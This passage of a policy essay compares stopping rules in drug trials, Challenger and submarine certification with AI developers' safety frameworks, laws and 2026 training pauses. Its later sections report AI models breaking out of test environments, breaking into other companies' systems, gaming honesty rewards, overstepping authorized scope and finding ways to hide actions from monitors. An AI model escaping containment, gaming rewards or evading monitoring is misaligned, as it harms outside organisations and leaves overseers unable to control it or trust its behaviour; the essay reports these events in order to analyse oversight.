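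Two trial plans show how high the standard for declaring a benefit can be. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* describes a trial that compared fluids with drugs that raise blood pressure. Halfway through, the board could declare a benefit only if the p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equally good, was 0.005 or less. At the end, 0.05 would be enough. The plan left stopping on safety grounds to the board, with no fixed rule. In *Posterior Left pericardiotomy for the prevention of postoperative Atrial fibrillation*, the plan for a heart surgery trial, the difference had to reach four standard deviations at the first check and three at the next.

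Boards often have more discretion over stopping for harm. *Rationale and design of the randomized multicentre His Optimized Pacing Evaluated*, which describes a trial of a heart pacing method, says that the board will recommend stopping if deaths rise significantly among treated patients, which means a difference of about two standard deviations by the usual 5 percent threshold. According to *Women's Health Initiative Strong and Healthy Pragmatic Physical Activity Intervention Trial*, the board of a trial of exercise in older women went further. It set no rule for stopping early for benefit, because a definitive answer would be worth more than an early one, but it continued to monitor safety.

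The difference is justified. If a treatment shows signs of killing people, doctors do not need to know exactly how dangerous it is before they stop using it, because some participants would die if the trial continued long enough to find out.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how many deaths this can involve. People often have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can develop into a fatal rhythm. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes how CAST tested this by giving patients encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo.

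In April 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial on the board's advice. Their preliminary report that August recorded 56 deaths among 730 patients on those two drugs and 22 among 725 on the matching placebo. The drugs appeared to have more than doubled the risk of death. In a simple comparison, the two death rates differed by about 3.9 standard deviations, so the evidence of harm nearly met even the strictest rule for benefit described above.

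The table shows roughly how many deaths it would take to reach different thresholds at the rates in that report.

| Difference required | Expected deaths in both groups | Extra deaths on the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 20 | 9 |
| 3 standard deviations | 45 | 20 |
| 4 standard deviations | 81 | 35 |

Requiring a difference of four standard deviations instead of two before stopping would lead to about 26 more deaths in the trial. But a board checks the data repeatedly, so stopping whenever the difference reaches two would raise the risk of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5 percent threshold, a drug that has no effect on deaths has about a 14 percent chance of appearing harmful or beneficial at least once. Boards therefore have to weigh the additional deaths a longer trial might cause against the risk of abandoning a useful drug because of a chance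 result.

### A limit that evidence can meet

A workable rule requires adequate evidence that the risk is within a stated limit. SUBSAFE requires evidence that a submarine meets a written standard, and a trial board works with agreed levels of statistical evidence. None of the arrangements above requires proof of complete safety. Critics of putting the burden of proof on those who want to proceed often point out, correctly, that nobody can prove a launch, a submarine or a drug completely safe, and a rule that required such proof would be a ban.

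For Challenger, that could have meant asking Thiokol to show that an O-ring at 29°F would seal, with some margin, in a joint that opened as fast and as far as a real one. Engineers could design a test for this, but not one to show that Challenger was "safe." The limit also has to be realistic to meet, which rules out demanding proof of a very low risk from flights alone.

Someone still has to choose the limit, and reasonable people will disagree about it. It is better to have that argument before a launch is pending. If a senior official then decides to exceed the limit, as Griffin did, everyone can see the decision and who made it.

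### The harm done by waiting

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require people to prevent possible harm even when the evidence is uncertain, give no guidance because caution can cause harm too. Delaying a medicine may protect some patients from side effects while others die for lack of treatment. Taken literally, the principle would forbid both approving the medicine and withholding it.

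Sunstein's argument is a good objection to any rule that counts only the risks of going ahead, but not to a limit that also takes the harm of delay into account. Waiting for a warmer afternoon would have done NASA very little harm, and the Starliner astronauts had another way home. A patient dying of a disease with no treatment loses much more by waiting, so it is reasonable to accept weaker evidence for a drug that might help. Sunstein supports precautions against catastrophes, so his view is closer to this than his attack on the principle might suggest.

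Critics of slow drug approval also argue that regulators notice the victims of bad drugs more than the people who die waiting for good ones. This bias is real, but the victims of bad drugs can also go unnoticed. Doctors were already prescribing encainide and flecainide before CAST, and when a heart patient on one of them died, the death looked like the result of heart disease. The harm became clear only when the trial compared the drugs with a placebo. Trials can also correct excessive caution. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, unexpected trial results led to the wide use of beta-blockers for heart failure, while others restricted the use of flecainide.

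### False alarms and tired people

Frequent stops can make people less willing to listen to the next warning. Michigan Public (2026) reports Isaacman's view that more than 30 launch attempts for the Starliner mission created "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue." If he is right, the delays meant to protect the crew may have contributed to worse decisions later.

Reminding people that most justified stops look needless afterwards helps, unless a rule stops almost everything. In that case, the stops need to be less disruptive, for instance by restricting a submarine's depth instead of keeping it in port, or by launching later the same day. Managers should also look at why the stops keep happening. Thirty interrupted launch attempts may mean that the limits are too tight or that the spacecraft is not ready.

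### When the certificate becomes paperwork

Requiring evidence can produce documents that nobody uses to make a decision. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had replaced independent checks with detailed processes that produced "massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus." NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board's investigation did not support this claim.

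The same thing can happen to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. He also found that they had treated the work largely as a paper exercise and missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. Formally, the aircraft had to be shown to be safe, but they had decided that it was before they looked at the evidence.

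Paperwork can also be accurate but address the wrong question. The CAST drugs did suppress extra heartbeats. Doctors had accepted this as a sign that the drugs would save lives, and a company could show it much faster than a reduction in deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Holman's argument that the drug industry's financial interests played a large part in the mistake.

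SUBSAFE's separate inspectors are the best available protection against the first problem, because they do not depend on the project being approved. They cannot fully protect against a badly chosen standard, so someone also has to keep checking the standard against accidents and new tests. A simple test of whether certification still matters is whether anyone is ever refused. For nine years the Navy would not let Boise dive because it lacked a certificate, even though the Navy had few submarines to spare and ended up retiring the boat.

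## Who has to prove what in AI company frameworks and laws

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, must decide whether to train a more powerful model and later whether to deploy it, or let people use it. Both choices resemble a launch decision. Since 2023, several of these companies have published rules for making them, and governments have begun to pass laws about them. In 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in its overview *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Many of the rules put the burden of proof on the developer, at least on paper, but they are vaguer about how strong the proof must be. The developer also usually judges whether it has met the burden.

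### The case for each burden

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer should have to show a regulator that it keeps certain risks below limits the regulator has set. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. It quotes Feynman's warning about erosion and blow-by, and treats a poorly understood system as a risk in itself.

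These limits specify no time period, so a developer could not tell whether 1 in 100,000 applied to a year or to the whole life of a model. A safe track record could not show that a model meets them, because by the formula for a run of successes, ruling out a risk above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent trials without a catastrophe. Wasil and colleagues would therefore also accept evidence about a model's internal workings and how the developer trained it. But they conceded in 2024 that research on those workings had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a developer's case for safety.

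Two other papers from 2024 describe how a developer could present its evidence in a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly otherwise. The developer writes the case, a separate reviewer examines it, and a company board or regulator decides. The case must also state the conditions under which it holds. In their example, the developer must write a new case once the model improves by more than a stated margin. Thiokol's certificate for Challenger included no temperature limit of this kind.

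Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it.
- Control: it could, but the safeguards around it prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned trust judge it safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. None of their sixteen example arguments got top marks for being practical, strong and usable on very powerful models. They also recommend that someone write an opposing "risk case" so that reviewers hear both sides, as in a trial.

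The two papers give very different examples of acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues use a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe while a model is in use. Buhl and colleagues use a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The figures are not directly comparable because the definitions differ, but people who agree that the developer has the burden of proof can still disagree widely about what would meet it.

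The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely. Signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not specify who would decide whether a consensus existed. A determined minority of scientists might keep the ban in place for a long time, which is hard to defend unless a mistake would be irreversible.

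The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the model and can run the tests, while outsiders see what the company shows them. The burden also gives developers a reason to run those tests, as it does with a launch.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He argues that societies learn what a technology is good for, and how to fix its problems, mainly by using it. In his view, a rule based on the worst imaginable case prevents this learning, and the benefits lost as a result can't be counted.

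In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add a more specific objection, that whether a model does harm often depends on how people use it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, so no test of the model alone can show that it is safe. They prefer to strengthen the defenses around it, such as email filters and computer security. They also warn that restricting AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They support measures that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, but consider forecasts of AI catastrophe too speculative to justify drastic restrictions.

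Their objection is strong for fraud and weaker for harm that occurs before a model has any customers. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Only OpenAI could have produced evidence beforehand that its test environment would contain them. Thierer's advice to fix problems as they appear is sensible when the damage is repairable, as it seems to have been in this case, but it gives no protection against a first failure that does irreparable damage.

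### What follows when a company cannot rule out a danger

Under company policies, the company usually decides first whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to assume a model has the capability when they are unsure.

In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3. This meant tighter security to prevent theft of the model, as well as filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, the inability argument had become too weak, so Anthropic relied on control.

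*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability for OpenAI's models. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and requires safeguards before deployment. One with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes and requires safeguards during development as well. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that by December the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk.

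| Model | The doubt | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Whether it needed ASL-3 protections | Released it with them |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Whether it was High for biology | Released it with High safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Whether it was High for cybersecurity | Released it with High safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Whether it was Critical for cybersecurity | Paused internal work that lacked the strictest safeguards |

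Doubt led to a halt only in the last case, and that halt was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had determined on 7 August that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities. Some training and testing already met the stricter requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks had to wait. On 1 September OpenAI stopped treating the matter as uncertain and named Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later because it believed its safeguards were now sufficient. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

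A company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can reasonably add safeguards instead of halting. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the model has a dangerous capability, and that releasing such a model without protection would do 100 units of harm. Safeguards cause a loss of 5 units and prevent 90 percent of the harm, while a halt causes a loss of 15 and prevents all of it. The expected loss is then 20 for releasing without protection, 15 for halting, and 7 for releasing with safeguards. Halting becomes best only if the safeguards prevent less than half of the harm. A precautionary designation therefore depends on the judgment that the safeguards work, and doubt about whether they do should not count in the company's favor.

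OpenAI's August rules for monitoring put the burden of proof more firmly on those who want to proceed. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On the night before Challenger's launch, a rule like this would have kept the shuttle on the ground, since nobody could conclusively show that Boisjoly was wrong. Such a rule is easier to accept when a pause affects one experiment for a few hours. It also works only if the monitor detects the problem.

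### Promises to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that defines its safety levels, long had the clearest promise to pause. From its first version in September 2023, it committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what other companies were doing. A 2024 version already weakened this promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

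Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Inadequate safeguards are therefore no longer enough reason to stop. People arguing for a pause must also show that Anthropic is well ahead, which shifts part of the burden of proof onto them.

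Anthropic had a serious reason for the change. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the pause removes only a small part of the total risk and may leave the least careful company in front. In the break-even formula, a smaller reduction in risk justifies a smaller cost of delay. But every company can make this argument about the others, and each judges its own lead. Anthropic can still choose to wait. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

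OpenAI's policy has a similar exception, quoted by AINews, that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed before using it. Even without the exception, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee provides oversight. Griffin had much the same authority as those leaders when he launched STS-121 over two no-go votes.

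OpenAI's public promises also differ in where they place the burden of proof. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September 2026, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop when proceeding "would pose an unacceptable safety risk." Read literally, this means somebody has to establish the risk before anything stops. In the same post, he wrote that developers should have to demonstrate effective safeguards, which puts the burden on them. OpenAI paused some training later that month and promised to resume "only when we are confident" of having additional safeguards, the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported. That promise makes a continued pause the default and OpenAI's own confidence the standard for resuming.

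### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's most demanding rules concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

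The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published a detailed account of the guidelines. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the process works as follows:

1. The training team writes a case covering the model's behavior, the isolation of its test environment, and live monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
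3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

Several of these steps address failures in the Challenger decision. Kilminster's telefax did not mention that any engineer disagreed, whereas this process shows a written dissent to everyone who must approve. The fourth step settles in advance whether a new condition reopens an earlier approval, which Thiokol and Marshall never settled.

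The September guidelines seem weaker than the August rules on one point. As 卜 describes them, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, whereas the August rules required staff to show that the alert was false. An automatic pause is harder to forget, but acknowledging an alert is much easier than disproving it.

The reviewers all work for OpenAI, and a veto does little if its holders share the same incentives. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi called the guidelines far better than current practice but wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto too. He also wanted OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model tries to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That is good advice given the research on near misses, because it is easy to count a blocked attempt as a success for the safeguard. The post also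 quotes a blunter critic, Sean Heelan, who thought OpenAI was assuming that training must go ahead while it tried to minimize incidents. He wanted OpenAI to first guarantee no interference with other people's systems, and he considered the difficulty of doing so to be the company's problem.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the September guidelines did not cover deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the group's review is apparently optional. There is also little agreement yet on what a good AI safety case contains. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate "nascent," and Buhl and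 colleagues acknowledge critics' view that safety cases in other industries can give false assurance.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the burden of proof differs from one enforcement step to the next.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in the most strictly regulated group, models with "systemic risk." The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject arguments it finds insufficiently supported, so the burden of proof at this step is on the developer. Developers of models in this group must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

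The developer does not need the Commission's permission to release the model, though. To intervene, the Commission has to build a case. It can demand documents and test the model itself. It can require new safeguards if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and where "necessary and appropriate" it can have the model restricted or withdrawn. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. "Serious and substantiated concern" is a much lower standard than proof that harm will occur, and Thiokol's engineers could probably have met it.

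A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it promise to proceed only if they determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, but they must explain the decision in a report to the Commission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company follows the code and California's law. It covers released models but only some risks from models used internally. This leaves a gap, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework goes beyond current legal requirements.

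California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and report critical incidents to the state. The state can fine a company for breaking these rules or for making false statements. In legal terms, the developer must produce evidence but doesn't have to persuade anyone. SB 53 would not stop a company from releasing a model that it had honestly reported to be quite dangerous.

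California had considered asking for more. An early draft of a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination," which Clymer and colleagues found nebulous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a later version. In 2026 he asked experts to recommend safeguards, including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models, according to Gulf News.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 drops this ban and largely follows California's approach of disclosure and incident reports. Lehane lists the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 among the measures OpenAI has supported, and hopes that states will converge on common safeguards for Congress to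 adopt.

The only federal arrangement is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It gives nobody the legal power to stop a model, and companies can withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed it but argued that even one company abandoning its promises would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

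### Proposals for a power to block models

In October 2026 Anthropic gave US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that officials would first have to determine that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Critics quoted in *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) objected that this would let technology companies dictate an acceptable number of casualties.

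The word "imminently" is troubling because it puts the burden on the government and sets a high standard. A model that might help someone build a weapon next year could be very dangerous without posing an imminent risk. The figures are less troubling because any limit on risk has to tolerate some harm. California uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess.

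Amodei's later outline seems to ask for less proof of danger. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Another would allow blocking training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in its safeguards. Under that principle, the reason for stopping is inadequate safeguards, as it was in Anthropic's policy before February.

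A third principle would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Like a temperature limit in the Launch Commit Criteria, this rule would settle the question before the day of the decision. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, and that under Amodei's plan companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

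OpenAI published its own proposal hours later. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each agreed limit. The first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behavior. This clearly puts the burden of proof on developers who want to proceed, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify those OpenAI has published. Companies would need a better common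 measure before they could agree whether a model had reached a limit.

Other politicians want to go further. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Unlike the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, a permanent ban has no burden of proof, because no evidence could lift it without a new law. In Florida, according to thezvi, the attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its guardrails. A plaintiff normally has to persuade the court to grant such an order. If he succeeds, OpenAI would have to satisfy the third parties before it could continue development.

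None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled, but Democrats take control of Congress in January, and their leaders have called for a bill. The table compares the main positions, policies and laws.

| Actor or rule | Default if the evidence settles nothing | Standard of proof | Who judges |
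|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | No development or deployment | Risk is below a set limit, such as 1 in 100,000 | Regulator |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Unspecified |
| Thierer | Innovation continues | Compelling case that serious harm will follow | Government |
| Anthropic before February 2026 | Pause | Safeguards meet the level the model requires | Anthropic |
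| Anthropic since February 2026 | Continue, unless Anthropic has a significant lead | Adequate safeguards, if it has that lead | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No deployment at High, and no development at Critical | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI's leaders |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | No reinforcement learning run | A safety case that no senior reviewer vetoes | OpenAI's senior leaders |
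| EU AI Act | Model stays available | "Serious and substantiated concern" to require safeguards; "necessary and appropriate" to withdraw a model | European Commission |
| California and New York | Release, once the developer has made its disclosures | None for safety | The company; the state enforces disclosure |
| White House accord | Continue | None that is legally binding | The company, with an outside auditor |
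| Anthropic's draft bill | Release | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | US government |
| OpenAI's November proposal | No system beyond the next limit | "Sufficient" safeguards | Left open |

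## AI laboratories' pauses in 2026 and the limits of the Challenger comparison

Between February and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed parts of their work at least eight times. Some stops came after AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers, when nobody needed persuading that the danger was real. Thiokol's engineers were warning of something that had not happened yet, so the closer parallels are the stops prompted by test results or odd behavior in training.

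| Stop | What prompted it | Harm outside the company by then | What stopped | What had to happen first to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs that a model was gaming its rewards | None | One training run, rolled back by three days | Changes to the training tasks |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks appearing faster than staff could check them | None | All changes to those tasks, for about a month | A new review of each repaired task |
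| OpenAI, before 20 July | A model that kept working around limits in a trial with employees | Little | Employees' access to the model | New tests, more training and rebuilt monitoring |
| OpenAI, July to 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Some training and use of its latest models | New security requirements and evidence of good behavior |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Tests suggesting that Astra might be a critical cyber risk | None from Astra | Work on Astra without the strictest safeguards | A move to more secure systems |
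| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by Claude models during outside tests | Yes | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training tasks | Better isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model that reached the internet | None, by OpenAI's account | Training and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | None from this model | The public release planned for October | Unclear |

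### Stops after something went wrong

Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed the work one task at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

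On 30 July, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its own models, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported further unauthorized actions by a Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused some higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks, for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pauses on 31 August. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

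According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Part of its training was probably already on hold by then. This doesn't contradict the statement, because Anthropic paused some environments and not whole models, but anyone who read only the statement would have assumed that work was continuing as usual.

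These pauses are more like NASA's grounding of the shuttle after Challenger than like Thiokol's advice before the launch. The companies had already seen the damage and had to decide how much to stop and for how long.

OpenAI's September pause followed a near miss in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access before OpenAI contained it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted on 1 October, so the pause would have begun on 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it. An Associated Press story published by Arab News, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, instead linked the pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. If The Tribune's account is right, OpenAI could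 have counted the contained escape as a success for its containment, but it treated the escape as a failure and stopped, as NASA failed to do after flight 51-B.

### Stops on test results

OpenAI used evaluations to make its August decision on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI knew only that Astra might have crossed the risk threshold, and Thiokol's engineers were in roughly the same position with their cold O-rings. But OpenAI had a written policy that already specified what to do at that level of risk, while the shuttle's launch criteria contained no temperature limit for the joints. OpenAI was also deciding about its own product, whereas Thiokol was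 advising a customer that found its recommendation appalling.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is an even closer match, because a launch was already planned. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorized. The testers had seen the model overstep, whereas nobody had seen a joint leak with its O-rings at 29°F. In that respect the evidence was better than Boisjoly's, though it was still far from evidence of a catastrophe.

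Neither decision shows whether OpenAI would pause because of test results alone, without a recent embarrassment. OpenAI slowed Astra within a month of the Hugging Face break-in, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during or just after another embarrassing disclosure. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to argue against launching after 24 successful flights.

Two stops by Anthropic are better evidence on this point because they came before the summer's incidents. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling on caveats to earn a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of training and changed the environments that had taught the model these habits. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was building them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments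 in use and put them back only after staff had fixed them. Both stops sacrificed fairly little, so they are a poor guide to whether Anthropic would give up a major release on similar evidence.

OpenAI similarly withdrew a model from a limited internal trial before 20 July because it kept probing for ways around its restrictions, IT Brief New Zealand reports. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, trained the model further and restored restricted access. It found that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in use. Thiokol lacked this kind of link between test results and performance in use.

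The Rogers Commission could question Mason, Lund and Hardy about what each had said. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September and Anthropic's of 31 August do not name anyone who decided to stop or restart, or anyone who disagreed. Readers therefore cannot tell from them whether an engineer wanted a longer pause and was overruled.

### What was enough to restart

OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as intended, before it restarted its largest training run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

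In the post, OpenAI reports tests in which it set difficult hacking tasks and placed traps nearby, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the traps in 56 percent of tests when run without its production safeguards. Astra never did. This is encouraging about Astra, but the large run was for later versions, and OpenAI does not say how bad a result would have kept that run on hold.

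In September OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. RBC-Ukraine (2026), relaying Axios, reported that the condition also included improvements in alignment. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, blocked internet access and resumed training. News reports of the restart describe better security and monitoring but don't mention better-behaved models, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the alignment condition or dropped it.

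OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes, which matter because the agents OpenAI most needs to contain are good at solving difficult problems.

Outsiders had confirmed little of this three weeks after the restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organization that evaluates AI safety, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

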